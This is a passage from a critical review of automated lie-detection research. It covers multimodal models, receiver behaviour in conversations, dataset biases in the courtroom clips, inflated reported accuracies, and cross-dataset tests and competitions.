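A model can judge a recording with sound from the words alone, without using tone or expression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* separated the words from the video. Given only the video of the courtroom clips, the video models LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL were right 52% and 51% of the time. With the transcript as well, they reached about 64%. GPT-4o reached 80% using only the transcript and a few labelled examples, although some of these trials were public and it may have known about them. On the Miami recordings, where outside knowledge could hardly help, GPT-4o scored 56% and the video models stayed close to 50% with or without the transcript.

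The video scores were poor partly because the models received so few frames. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's recommended input is 16 frames per video, or one frame every 1.75 seconds for a 28-second courtroom clip. A micro-expression would usually fall between frames. The model's descriptions also contained errors about larger movements, such as "minimal hand gestures" for a clip in which human coders had recorded complex ones.

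The models also made mistakes in using the speakers' words. When Llama 3.1 explained its verdicts on the Miami recordings, it cited vagueness 16 times, always as a sign of lying, but 11 of the 16 statements were true. Like many people, it relied on a plausible rule that didn't work here.

A separate test used the party game Werewolf, in which players lie to hide their roles. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label statements as true, false or neutral, with neutral meant for questions and guesses. On novice players' statements that were actually true or false, GPT-4o mini was right 39% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26% and GPT-5 mini 10%. These scores are low largely because the models chose "neutral" so often, and with three possible answers, chance is not 50%. Llama 3 scored 69% but identified none of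 the lies.

Removing the earlier conversation cut GPT-4o mini's score from 39% to 13%, so it depended heavily on what players had said before. Making it describe the speaker's face, body or voice before judging lowered its score by 2 to 7 points each time, and Qwen2.5-VL's score also fell. Keeping a written record of what each player knew and claimed raised both models' scores by about 2 points. The percentages imply only about 127 true or false statements, so these small changes represent few statements, but they all suggest that words helped the models more than expressions did. A closely related paper, also called *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), found that GPT-4o mini distinguished truths from lies best with text alone, for both novice and experienced players.

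Huang and colleagues obtained the main contrary result. Using silent video, GPT-4o with no training for the task was right on 66% of clips from DOLOS, a game-show collection, where always answering "lie" would score 54%. It scored 57% and 54% on two laboratory collections. The game-show images evidently contained useful information, though not necessarily in the speaker's expression.

Research on other tasks suggests that the difficulty lies partly in how models use the channels. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that models that accept sound retained information about tone of voice up to the point where the language model takes over, but made too little use of it in their answers. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) studied clips in which the words suggest the wrong emotion. Models given only the muted video were right on 61% to 69% of the clips, but often switched from a correct answer to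 a wrong one when they also received the transcript. This is worrying for lie detection because liars choose their words to mislead.

*What Does the Model See?* (2026) measured how much models could gain from using the channels better when classifying online videos, a task unrelated to lying. Across 36 comparisons, giving a model text and video together typically did no better than giving it the stronger of the two alone. Yet the model often made different mistakes with text than with video. Always knowing which of the two to trust would have raised average F1 by a median of 0.07, a gain the models mostly failed to achieve.

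## What changes when the receiver is recorded too

Most of the classifiers described so far used the sender's own words, voice and face. But in a conversation the receiver responds, by nodding, smiling, hesitating and asking questions. If receivers behave differently when someone is lying to them, even without noticing the lie, recording them could improve a classifier.

### Why a receiver's behaviour might help

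The idea comes from Interpersonal Deception Theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996. They were more interested in how the two people affect each other than in what escapes from the sender, which is the main concern of leakage theory. A liar watches the listener for signs of doubt and adjusts the story, or how they tell it, to keep the listener's trust. The listener reacts, perhaps with suspicion or warmth, and the liar adjusts again. On this view, signs of lying change as the conversation goes on, and some show only in how the two people respond to each other.

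The receivers in these experiments don't know whether the sender is lying, so any clue in their behaviour must come from something the sender said or did. A perfect record of the sender would already contain that information, but classifiers work from a very imperfect one. A classifier without access to words can't detect that a story has stopped making sense, but it might measure the listener's puzzled pause.

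The receiver's behaviour can also help explain the sender's. People tend to speak louder when their partner does, so a loud answer means less if the question was loud too. Adjusting for the receiver would probably help only a little. If the loudness of the two voices had a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment would strengthen a cue of 0.2 standard deviations to 0.23, and the best possible accuracy with that cue alone would rise from 54.0% to 54.6%.

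### Moving together

People in conversation often match each other's behavior without meaning to, for instance by nodding or shifting position at about the same time. Researchers call this coordination, and it usually goes with rapport. Lying might disrupt it, or it might increase it, since a liar who is anxious to be believed might match the other person more closely than usual.

*Conversing with a devil's advocate* (Duran and Fusaroli, 2017) analysed two eight-minute conversations from each of 46 pairs of students, on subjects such as abortion or the legal drinking age. In one conversation, both students gave their real opinions. In the other, the researchers had asked one of them to secretly argue the opposite of what they believed. Some pairs appeared to agree and others to disagree. None of the partners reported suspecting anything, so conscious suspicion can't explain changes in their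 behaviour.

Software measured how much the picture around each head changed, six times a second. It then correlated the two people's movements in ten-second windows, both with the readings aligned in time and with one person's readings shifted by up to five seconds. A high correlation after a shift means one person tends to follow the other.

When the students appeared to disagree, the correlation between their movements at the same moment averaged 0.13 in deceptive conversations and 0.07 in honest ones. When they appeared to agree, it averaged 0.09 in both. The researchers suggest that deceivers pay closest attention to their partners when they are most at risk of not being believed. The software found almost no coordination when it paired each deceiver with a partner from a different conversation, so the coordination came from the interaction, not from a general tendency to move in similar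 ways.

A difference between averages doesn't mean that software can classify a new conversation. To test whether it can, Duran and Fusaroli started with 20 measures of coordination and kept each pair's conversations together in either the training or the test data. Only head coordination at a delay of about two seconds proved useful for detecting deception, with an accuracy of 66% (confidence interval 54% to 77%). They seem to have used the test pairs as well when choosing this measure, which would make the 66% somewhat optimistic.

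The researchers concluded that deception is easier to see when one compares a pair's deceptive conversation with the same pair's honest one. Their experiment allowed this because every pair had both. An investigator usually has one conversation and doesn't know whether it is honest or deceptive.

Van Der Zee, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *A liar and a copycat*, used motion sensors on the head, chest and wrists instead of video. In their first experiment, they analysed 43 pairs of male students, each with an interviewer and an interviewee. Each interviewee truthfully described an informal chat, hid that he had cheated on a wooden puzzle, and falsely claimed to have played a game of Cluedo. Half of the interviewees told the Cluedo story in the normal order and half told it backwards, which is harder.

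| Lie | Coordination compared with the truthful account | Lies the interviewers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the cheating | lower (0.57) | 16% |
| Invented game, normal order | higher (0.58) | 32% |
| Invented game, told backwards | higher (0.98) | 57% |

The numbers in the middle column are in standard deviations of the change within pairs. A rule that treated copying as a sign of lying would have worked for the invented games. But it would have made interviewees look more honest when they hid their cheating, the lie interviewers missed most often, than when they told the truth.

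A second experiment, with 42 pairs, found the same pattern and tested one explanation for it. Liars might copy more because they watch the interviewer more closely, as Interpersonal Deception Theory suggests. Van Der Zee and colleagues asked some interviewees to pay extra attention to the interviewer's movements and others to the interviewer's words. Neither instruction affected coordination. Interviewees also didn't report watching more closely when they lied, though the researchers acknowledge that interviewees may not know what they were attending to. In the first experiment, coordination was also unrelated to how suspicious the interviewer was. The researchers think mental effort is the more likely cause, because copying is automatic and people may rely on it more when they have little attention to spare.

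Nobody in either experiment truthfully described a game of Cluedo or told a true story backwards, so the results can't separate the effect of lying from the effects of the topic and the task's difficulty. An honest witness asked by police to recount an evening in reverse might coordinate just as much as a liar. Van Der Zee and colleagues leave open whether the cue can distinguish a lie from a true statement that is hard to produce.

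### Smiles and follow-up questions

The receiver's face can also be informative by itself. Sen, Hasan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues*, analysed video calls between 151 pairs of people. One person, the witness, studied a photograph for 30 seconds. The software then told the witness either to describe it truthfully or to pretend that it showed something else, such as a rocket. The other person, the interrogator, hadn't seen the photograph and had to decide after about three minutes of questions whether the witness was lying. Interrogators earned $5 for a correct verdict, and witnesses earned $5 if they were believed.

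Witnesses smiled about equally often whether they were lying or not, with a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations. Their interrogators' smiling differed more. The software detected AU12, the pull on the lip corners, in 36% of an interrogator's video frames when the witness was lying and 24% when the witness was honest, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Interrogators also returned 58% of liars' smiles and 40% of truth tellers' smiles, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations.

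Interrogators' verdicts were right only 57% of the time, so it is unlikely that they smiled because they had detected the lies. Sen and colleagues suggest that liars were working harder to be liked. It is also possible that improvised descriptions of an imaginary rocket were funnier than accurate descriptions of a photograph. In that case, the smiles would be of little use for detecting lies about serious subjects.

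The evidence for these two differences is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested smiling in eight ways. After they corrected for this, interrogators smiled significantly more at liars by one statistical test (p = 0.04) but not by another (p = 0.14). The result for returned smiles was stronger (p = 0.008), but the two findings are not independent. The software counted a smile as returned if the other person was smiling at any point in the next 2.5 seconds, so an interrogator who smiled more in general would be counted as returning more smiles just by chance.

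Sen and colleagues did not train a classifier, but the formula for a single cue gives a maximum accuracy of 58% for a difference of 0.40 and 60% for 0.53. A classifier using only the interrogator's smile would therefore have been about as accurate as the interrogator, and more accurate than one using only the witness's smile.

In these experiments, lying seems to make two people match each other's behavior more in some situations and less in others, depending on who is following whom, how hard the lie is and whether the two are in conflict. The witnesses in Sen's study returned fewer smiles when they lied, though that difference could be due to chance. Sen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people nodded in time with each other more when the speaker was honest.

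In the Columbia interviews, the receivers' own speech is also evidence. Interviewers asked more follow-up questions when they were suspicious, so a classifier could infer some of their suspicion from how often they spoke. But even if it inferred every interviewer's verdict correctly, those verdicts alone would make it right only 56.75% of the time. Combining them with Levitan's voice classifier, at 58.1%, would give about 60% if their errors were unrelated. The receivers' speech could add much more than this only if they reacted to lies they hadn't consciously noticed.

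### The Stockholm conversations

The Stockholm experiment is the most direct test of whether a receiver's data helps, because Samuels and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier with and without that data. The participants were 22 pairs of native Swedish speakers aged 18 to 67. Each person received a 100-kronor gift card, whether or not anyone believed them.

Each pair sat in front of separate cameras and chatted for about a minute while the researchers checked the equipment. The receiver then asked about each of the sender's prepared statements in seven two-minute rounds, which took around 15 minutes in total. Afterward, the researchers put a screen between the two people, and both filled in questionnaires about the conversation and how truthful the other person had seemed.

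The ten liars lied in all seven rounds and the twelve honest senders never lied, so each dyad had a single label. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* instead labels every utterance in its Werewolf games, using the rules of the game. A single label for a whole conversation doesn't identify the moments that matter for classification. The classifier also had only 22 labels to learn from, although the Stockholm software produced about two million measurements per person.

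The researchers rescaled every feature by participant, as Levitan did with the Columbia voices, but in Stockholm this meant the classifiers could detect only patterns that varied during the conversation. A sender who lied throughout might have spoken at a higher pitch throughout, and rescaling removes a constant shift like that.

Samuels and colleagues tried three classifiers designed for series of measurements over time. Rocket slides many short random patterns along each series and records how well they match. Canonical Interval Forest builds decision trees from summaries of random stretches of the series. Z-Time converts the series into simplified events and examines their order and overlap. The researchers used the standard settings for all three, which avoided the common problem of inflating scores by tuning the settings.

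They also combined voice and face. For early fusion, they had to compress both series to the same 10,000 time steps, and the best result was 64%. For late fusion, Rocket made separate estimates from the voice and the face, and a small decision tree combined these into a verdict. The table shows the results for single channels and late fusion, with ranges covering the three classifiers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Correct out of 22 |
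|---|---|---|
| Sender's voice | 64% | 14 |
| Both voices | 64–68% | 14–15 |
| Sender's face | 36–41% | 8–9 |
| Both faces | 41–55% | 9–12 |
| Late fusion: sender's voice, sender's face | 73% | 16 |
| Late fusion: sender's voice, both faces | 45% | 10 |
| Late fusion: both voices, sender's face | 77% | 17 |
| Late fusion: both voices, both faces | 50% | 11 |
| Receivers | 59% | 13 |
| Calling every sender honest | 55% | 12 |

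The best classifier used both voices but only the sender's face. The paper's abstract, first posted in June 2025, instead attributes the best accuracy, 71%, to a model that used both participants' voices and faces. The model that matches this description was right half the time. No number of correct verdicts out of 22 gives 71%, so the figure may come from an earlier analysis. It may also be a mix-up with another measure, because 71% of the senders the best model judged honest were honest.

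A more serious mistake is the text's statement that the best model never misclassified a dyad with a lying sender. The model missed five of the ten liars, but it never classified an honest sender as lying.

### How much the receivers' data added

According to the abstract, including data from both participants "significantly enhances" accuracy, but the published results include no significance test of that claim. The best model with data from the receiver classified 17 dyads correctly, one more than the best model without it.

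The other results are mixed. Across early and late fusion, the researchers' table allows nine comparisons that differ only in adding the receiver's voice, which raised the number of correct verdicts by 0.4 on average. In nine more comparisons, adding only the receiver's face lowered the number by 0.2 on average. The face helped in some cases, most clearly when Rocket had no voice data and went from 8 correct verdicts to 12. But in both late-fusion comparisons, adding the receiver's face led to six fewer correct verdicts.

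This last result is strange because Rocket was more accurate with both faces than with the sender's face alone, yet the decision tree did far better with the weaker, sender-only classifier. The tree may have learned to reverse that classifier's predictions. It was right on only 8 of 22 dyads, so reversing it would make it right on 14. Reversing the two-face classifier, which was right on 12, would make it right on only 10.

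If that is what happened, the sender's face may have contributed nothing real to the 77%. Someone flipping a coin would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven, so the face classifier could have done this badly by chance. A tree could also learn to exploit the slight bias in leave-one-out testing without any information about lying. This explanation is a conjecture, but other researchers could check it by inspecting the trees, because the code is public and the Stockholm team offers the extracted features on request.

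### Seventeen correct verdicts against thirteen

The best classifier was right about only four more dyads than the receivers were, so percentages make the gap look more solid than it is. The classifier and the receivers both classified all twelve honest senders as truthful. The whole difference comes from the liars, because the classifier identified five of them and the receivers identified one.

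With so few dyads, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 90% for the classifier and 39% to 77% for the receivers, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. A paired test is more appropriate because both judged the same conversations. It ignores the dyads on which both were right or both were wrong, and tests whether one judge was right on more of the remaining dyads than chance would explain.

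The published results don't show whether the one liar a receiver caught was among the five the classifier caught. If so, the receivers and the classifier differed on four dyads, and the classifier was right on all four. Four coin flips all land the same way 12.5% of the time. If not, they differed on six dyads, and the classifier was right on five. Six coin flips split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

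This test also treats the classifier as chosen in advance, although it was the best of 24 configurations. If 24 people each flipped a coin for every dyad, the best of them would typically get 15 or 16 right, and there would be an 18% chance that at least one got 17 or more. The configurations shared data and methods, so their results varied less than those of 24 independent people would, and luck alone would produce a best score of 17 or more less than 18% of the time.

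The full set of results is less impressive than the best one. The 24 configurations averaged 12.25 correct verdicts, barely more than the 12 that calling everyone honest would have produced. Nine beat the receivers, two tied and thirteen did worse. The nine included all six voice-only configurations, which is more encouraging than a single high score. But those six were only one or two dyads ahead, and they analysed the same voices, so they aren't six independent successes.

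A larger experiment could settle the question. If the true gap were 18 percentage points, and the two judges disagreed about as often as they may have in Stockholm, roughly 60 dyads would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a gap half that size with the same probability would take about 260 dyads.

### How ratings became verdicts

The receivers rated their partner's truthfulness on three 7-point scales, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted these ratings into verdicts. A badly placed cut-off could hide a real difference between the ratings that liars and honest senders received.

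Van Der Zee and colleagues also used a 7-point scale but stated how they scored it. They counted ratings of 5 to 7 as belief, 1 to 3 as disbelief, and a neutral 4 as always wrong. This gives human judges a lower score than a rule that gives half credit for being undecided. If Samuels and colleagues used a similar rule, the receivers may have been undecided about some of the liars they "missed" rather than believing them.

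The researchers could give the receivers the same help as the classifiers by choosing a cut-off for the receivers' ratings from 21 dyads and applying it to the one left out. They could also calculate the receivers' AUC from the ratings, which requires no cut-off. Until someone does either, the figure of one lie in ten is a poor measure of what the receivers noticed.

### How the researchers interpret the results

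Samuels and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did better because they lack people's truth bias. The best classifier doesn't fit this explanation well. It classified 17 of the 22 senders as honest when only 12 were, so it also had a strong truth bias, though a weaker one than the receivers had.

The researchers also see the weak results from the face as a challenge to leakage theory, and the stronger results from the voice as a sign that mental effort disrupts speech more than facial expression. Both ideas are plausible, and the second fits the finding that every voice classifier beat every face-only one. But the senders had rehearsed and had nothing to lose, so they had little reason to feel the strong emotions that leakage theory is about.

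The researchers take the success of late fusion as support for Interpersonal Deception Theory, because cues seem to emerge unevenly across channels during a conversation. If the theory is right, the receiver's reactions should also contain useful information, but the combined models did much worse when they included the receiver's face. Sen's interrogators smiled more at liars, but there was no clear sign of a similar pattern in Stockholm. The Swedish receivers may have reacted differently, or their reactions may have been too brief or too varied for a classifier to learn from 22 examples.

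Samuels and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They warn against overstating results from 22 dyads, and note that making many comparisons risks false positives and that strangers in a laboratory have little reason to fear getting caught. They did not preregister the study, which would have meant announcing the main comparison before seeing the data. They also note that trained students in an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues detected lies with 77.5% accuracy, slightly above the best model in the Samuels study.

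### Using recordings of both people

A classifier that depends on the receiver's reactions can be used only when the receiver is human. Some researchers have built automated kiosks that interview people with an animated character, so there are no human reactions to measure. Police and border officers do react, but many work from set questions and try to stay neutral. Their behaviour may differ greatly from that of Swedish strangers talking about cherished memories, so a classifier would need training on police or border interviews.

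Good recordings of two people are also harder to get than good recordings of one. Of the 398 pairs who completed Sen's online game, only 151 produced usable data. Most losses came from poor video, though some people misunderstood the instructions, moved out of view or ate during the session. Even after the researchers added automatic checks of each person's camera, connection and lighting, they could use only 127 of 258 pairs.

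A more basic problem is that the receiver's behaviour reflects the receiver's prejudices. An officer who distrusts a traveller's accent may smile less and ask more questions. A classifier that has learned to associate such behaviour with lying would give the traveller a higher suspicion score. The officer could easily take the score as independent confirmation, although it would partly measure the officer's own attitude. An officer could also change the score on purpose by acting differently.

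Tests of such a system would have to use different receivers, as well as different senders, in the training and test data. In Stockholm each receiver took part once, but a professional interviewer may appear in hundreds of recordings. If the same officer appears in both sets, a classifier can learn how that officer behaves when suspicious. This might be useful when that officer is interviewing, but the test score would be a poor guide to how well the system would work with other officers.

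## Why high scores shrink under stricter tests

A classifier with a high score may have learned how liars behave, or just some quirk of its training recordings. Testing it on people and settings absent from its training data helps show which. Much of the evidence concerns the collection of courtroom clips, on which the reported accuracy of some systems is as high as 99%.

### The courtroom clips

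The collection, released in 2015, has 61 clips labelled deceptive and 60 labelled truthful, showing 56 speakers (35 men and 21 women). According to *SVC 2026*, the clips come from well-known cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, testimonies from the Innocence Project (which works to free wrongly convicted people), and defendants' statements on television crime programmes. These speakers had far more at stake than students playing for $20. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) describes the collection as the only public video dataset of high-stakes lies its authors knew of. Constâncio and colleagues found that 17 of the 81 studies in their review used it.

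The first system tested on the clips was right 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 62% for people, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023). Later systems did better. In *Deception Detection in Videos*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) combined small movements, predicted facial expressions, the sound of the voice and the transcript. They used 104 of the clips and tested only on speakers not in the training data. Their best AUC was 0.88. This is the area under a precision-recall curve, which differs from the AUC used so far, but guessing would also score about 0.5 here.

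Wu and colleagues also had ten online workers watch each clip and vote on whether the speaker was truthful. Using the share of "untruthful" votes as a suspicion score gave an AUC of 0.81, and the researchers concluded that their system was about 7% better than an average person. But that score comes from pooling ten people's votes, which cancels out many individual mistakes. If the workers' errors were independent, people who were each right only about 60% of the time could produce it. The system's lead over a single person may therefore have been larger than 0.07.

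The best system's lead over the panel is less certain. Wu and colleagues tried seven types of classifier with eight sets of features, and the 56 AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. When the seven classifiers used all the features, they averaged 0.81, the same as the panel. With so few clips, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08, larger than the gap between the best system and the panel.

Mathur and Matarić (2020), in *Introducing Representations of Facial Affect in Automated Multimodal Deception Detection*, used 108 of the clips and also kept speakers separate. Facial movements, gaze and head position together gave an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for emotions estimated from the face, 0.79 for the voice and 0.66 for words. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.91 and an accuracy of 84%.

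Classifiers have done much worse on larger collections. The *GenLie* system scored 0.99 on the courtroom clips but only about 0.60 on the larger collections. Either high-stakes lies are much easier to detect, or something else makes the courtroom clips easy.

### What else the clips might reveal

The labels may favour anyone who judges by appearances. Jurors watch defendants testify before reaching a verdict, and they may be more likely to convict someone who seems dishonest. In this collection, a conviction led to a "deceptive" label. Viewers who later find the same defendant dishonest would count as correct even if the jury had made a mistake. A classifier could likewise score well by measuring how unconvincing someone looks.

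Truthful and deceptive speakers were also in different situations. Mathur and Matarić used software to rate how pleasant and how intense each speaker's facial emotions were, on scales from −1 to 1. Deceptive speakers averaged −0.07 for pleasantness and 0.21 for intensity, while truthful speakers averaged 0.06 and 0.13. The researchers see this as support for leakage theory. But a defendant facing prison has more to fear than someone who has been exonerated, and might well look more distressed even when both are telling the truth. To separate the effects of lying from those of circumstances, researchers would need true and false statements by the same people in the same situation, but most speakers in the collection appear only as liars or only as truth tellers.

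Human viewers also have clues that have little to do with behaviour. They may recognise a famous defendant, or infer from the words whether the speaker is a witness or the accused. The panel's good score is therefore weak evidence that lying was visible in the clips.

### Recognising the speaker

If most speakers have only one label, a classifier can do well by recognising faces instead of detecting lies, as Wu and colleagues warned. Mathur and Matarić's 108 clips show 47 people, so at least 62 of the clips must feature someone who appears more than once. Suppose every speaker had only one label, and researchers tested one clip at a time while leaving the speaker's other clips in the training data. A program that copied the label from another clip of the same face would be right on those 62 clips, and guessing on the other 46 would bring its accuracy to about 79%.

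Both teams avoided this problem by keeping the speakers in the training and test data separate. Neither reported a score for the same system with speakers mixed, so their results don't show how much the separation mattered. The clearest measurement still comes from Levitan's work on the Columbia interviews, where a neural network scored 14 points lower on speakers it had not trained on.

Keeping training and test speakers separate does not remove traits that many speakers share. Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, tested this by training a classifier to recognise the sex of the person in a courtroom clip, then using it as a lie detector that labelled every woman a liar and every man truthful. According to *Can lies be faked?*, their work showed a significant gender bias that a classifier could exploit. A rule based on sex also works on people who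 were not in the training data, so it could pass a speaker-independent test.

The clips are also unevenly split between men and women. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) kept 81 clips after discarding those in which its software couldn't find the speaker's face. It lists 53 female and 28 male "subjects", which must mean clips, because the whole collection has only 56 speakers. Only 21 of those speakers are women, so some women must appear in more than one clip. A few trials can therefore strongly influence what a classifier learns about women.

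### Small samples and near-identical examples

Thousands of examples can come from very few people. *Detecting deception using machine learning with facial expressions and pulse rate* (Tsuchiya, Hatano and Nishiyama, 2023) studied four male graduate students aged 23 to 25. Each student talked about pictures of buildings, anime characters and famous people, and lied whenever he liked. A webcam filmed his face and a smartwatch measured his pulse. Afterwards he watched the video and identified his lies. The researchers trained a separate random forest for each student, and the forests were right 77% to 87% of the time.

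The examples were single video frames, 30 for every second. The student with the 87% score contributed 2,025 frames of lying, or about 68 seconds of video. The researchers counted a lie as starting three seconds before the student spoke and ending five seconds after, so 68 seconds amounts to eight or nine lies. Each pulse measurement summarised 20 seconds of video, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical. If the researchers assigned frames to the training and test data at random, almost every test frame had a near-copy in the training data.

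Other choices probably raised the scores too. The researchers chose the eight-second window partly because it had given better results in preliminary trials, and they counted the rest of any longer lie as truthful. They also discarded most of the frames labeled truthful, so that half of the remaining frames were lies. For the first student, 75% of the frames the classifier flagged were lies. With the original mix of frames, that figure would have been about 33% at the same error rates.

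The models were right 77% to 84% of the time on role-played job interviews with the same four students, which is some evidence that they had learned to do more than recognize near-copies. But Tsuchiya and colleagues never tested a model on a fifth person, and no feature ranked among the five most important for all four students. They acknowledge that statistically rigorous results would require several thousand recordings, and describe their analysis as in the style of a case study.

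Near-copies could also affect much larger datasets. Crockett and O'Shea filmed people in a truthful or deceptive role-play and used a sliding one-second window to produce 86,584 examples. Constâncio and colleagues list the system's accuracy as 99.8%, the third-highest in their review. Unless the researchers kept each participant's examples together, in either the training data or the test data, that score is weak evidence of how well the system would work on strangers.

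### Publishing the best of many results

Luck probably raised the best courtroom scores, as it may have raised the best score among the 24 Stockholm configurations. Mathur and Matarić tried 103 combinations of channels and methods. They published AUCs for 33 ways of combining channels, which averaged 0.83, and gave the highest, 0.91, in their abstract. The average shows that the classifiers found some real pattern in the clips, and it is a better guide than the maximum to what a method chosen in advance would score.

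Choosing features can inflate results even more than choosing methods. Mathur and Matarić started with 12,833 measurements per clip and kept 110. The test was fair if they chose these using only the training clips in each round. But they published a single list of features, so they may have chosen it using all the clips, including the test clips. Even if all 12,833 measurements were useless, the 110 strongest would still appear to separate lies from truths by at least half a standard deviation, because there are so many measurements and so few clips.

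Wu and colleagues' results show a similar suspicious pattern. They published 28 results from classifiers that combined features, and none was lower than the result for the best of those features alone. With about 100 clips, adding a weak channel should sometimes lower the score by adding more noise than information, as it did in the Miami recordings. Extra channels would never lower the score if the researchers had chosen each channel's weight using the same clips they then scored. They say only that they set the weights by cross-validation, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

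Summaries can repeat a study's highest score without the conditions under which it was obtained. Constâncio and colleagues list Wu's score as 0.92, which places it among the 19 studies above 0.9, but that result required people to mark the speakers' facial expressions by hand. The fully automatic system scored 0.88, below that threshold.

The choice of instructions also affects how accurate general-purpose language models are. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models such as GPT-4o instructions based on different theories of deception. Accuracy varied by more than 40 percentage points between theories on one set of interviews about cheating, but stayed fairly stable on the courtroom and Miami material. A researcher who tried every version and published only the best could report very different results from one who tried a single version.

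### Testing on other people's recordings

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, so it is less likely to score well by accident. A classifier that has learned to rely on courtroom lighting or the sex of particular defendants should gain little from those cues in a laboratory or on a game show. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) set up an early benchmark for such tests, and Huang and colleagues have since used cross-dataset tests to compare their system, DecepGPT, with older ones.

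LieNet, one of the older systems, is a neural network that Constâncio and colleagues list at 96.7% accuracy. Huang and colleagues retrained and retested it on three collections: the DOLOS game-show clips, the Miami recordings, and Bag-of-Lies, in which 35 people described pictures and chose when to lie. They first trained and tested it on data from the same collection, then trained it on two collections and tested it on the third.

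| Test recordings | More common answer | LieNet, same collection | LieNet, other collections | DecepGPT, same collection | DecepGPT, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 53.7% | 56.5% | 54.4% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.2% | 59.8% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Miami | 50.0% | 53.5% | 51.1% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

LieNet scored far below 96.7% even when it was trained and tested on the same collection. On unfamiliar collections, it scored only one to five percentage points above the baseline of always giving the more common answer. Another older system, PECL, fell from 64.8% to 54.5% on DOLOS, less than a point above that baseline.

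DecepGPT held up better, losing about 40% of its average lead over the baseline but staying ahead on all three collections. Before the DOLOS test, it had trained only on laboratory recordings, so it couldn't have relied on anything peculiar to game shows. Huang and colleagues developed DecepGPT themselves and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. That could exaggerate its advantage over them, but it wouldn't explain why DecepGPT beat the baseline on unfamiliar recordings.

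DecepGPT's results on a newer collection, T4-Deception, are less encouraging. The clips come from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three people claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. DecepGPT was right on 61% to 65% of clips when trained and tested on the same country, and averaged about 58% when the countries differed. Unless Huang and colleagues balanced the test clips, which they don't mention doing, all 16 results are below the 66.7% a person could get by always answering "lie". They nevertheless describe the results as strong generalisation.

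Moving from low-stakes to high-stakes lies has produced a better result. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* used recordings of a laboratory game to help classify the courtroom clips, without training on the courtroom labels. Constâncio and colleagues list its AUC as 0.75, well below the 0.91 that Mathur and Matarić reached by training on courtroom speakers. The gap may partly reflect quirks in the courtroom labels that only the second classifier could learn, though a classifier should also do better when it is trained on the kind of lie it is tested on.

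### The 2026 challenge

Competitions offer another check, because the organisers choose the test and several teams take it. *SVC 2025* introduced a contest about the loss of performance when recordings come from a new source. *SVC 2026* provided the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies, the Miami recordings and *Box of Lies* for training. These four collections contain 1,815 clips, of which 69% are lies. The organisers supplied measurements of the face and voice, and teams could get the original recordings from the datasets' owners.

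The first-stage test used 382 clips from DOLOS, which comes from the British comedy game show *Would I Lie to You?*. The organisers published the leading results from the second phase:

| Place | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.35% | 63.9 |
| 2 | 57.62% | 7.69 |
| 3 | 57.22% | 11.31 |

It is unclear which clips these results cover. No whole number of correct answers out of 382 gives 71.35%, so the second phase must have used a different number of clips, but the organisers don't describe the change.

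Accuracy makes the second and third teams look moderately successful, but their F1 scores show that they almost always gave the same answer. F1 depends only on errors and on correct answers of one type, which the formula calls positives:

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + errors)

The second team misclassified 42.38% of clips. Given its F1 of 7.69%, its correct positives made up only 1.8% of all clips. The other 55.9% that it classified correctly were all negatives, so labeling every clip negative would have been right at least 55.9% of the time. If half of the team's few positive verdicts were wrong, labeling every clip negative would have matched the team's accuracy of 57.62%. The third team's correct positives made up 2.7% of clips.

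The organisers define positives as lies, but they code truths as 1, the value that scoring software usually treats as positive. If the final clips resembled the rest of DOLOS, where lies are slightly more common, truths were probably scored as positives. The second and third teams would then have called almost every clip a lie, a natural mistake for systems trained on more than twice as many lies as truths.

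To prevent this kind of failure, the second-placed system filtered out patterns that seemed specific to one collection, and its training discouraged it from using information that revealed which collection a clip came from. The winning team instead translated measurements of the face into plain descriptions, such as a particular movement being "clearly active", and gave these to a large language model. The model wrote an analysis and rated the speaker's mental load, conflicting emotions and attempts to suppress emotion. A final classifier combined this output with other measurements.

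The winner's lead of almost 14 points is too large to be luck if the test had a few hundred clips. If always giving the more common answer would have been right for 57.6% of the clips, the winner recognised about 60% of one class and 80% of the other, which would be an accuracy of about 70% on an even mix of lies and truths. The published scores alone don't rule out that the more common answer was right for as many as 74.6% of clips, which would put the winner below the baseline. That seems unlikely, because the test's mix of lies and truths would have to be very different from the rest of DOLOS.

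This is probably the best evidence that a classifier can learn something about lying from some recordings and apply it to others. But it is one success among 18 teams, and *Box of Lies* also comes from a comedy programme, so the training and test material had something in common. *SVC 2026* gives no human score for the test clips. The nearest comparison is with the show's panellists, who were right about 56% of the time, but they judged whole rounds instead of short clips and could ask questions.

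### Promising technology or pseudoscience

Reviews of the field can make it sound close to success. The science news service Scimex's press release *AI best suited to catch liars* promotes one such review. Constâncio and colleagues also call the results promising, because the accuracies in their review go up to 100%. They think that with enough investment, classifiers might match the few people said to detect lies with more than 90% accuracy.

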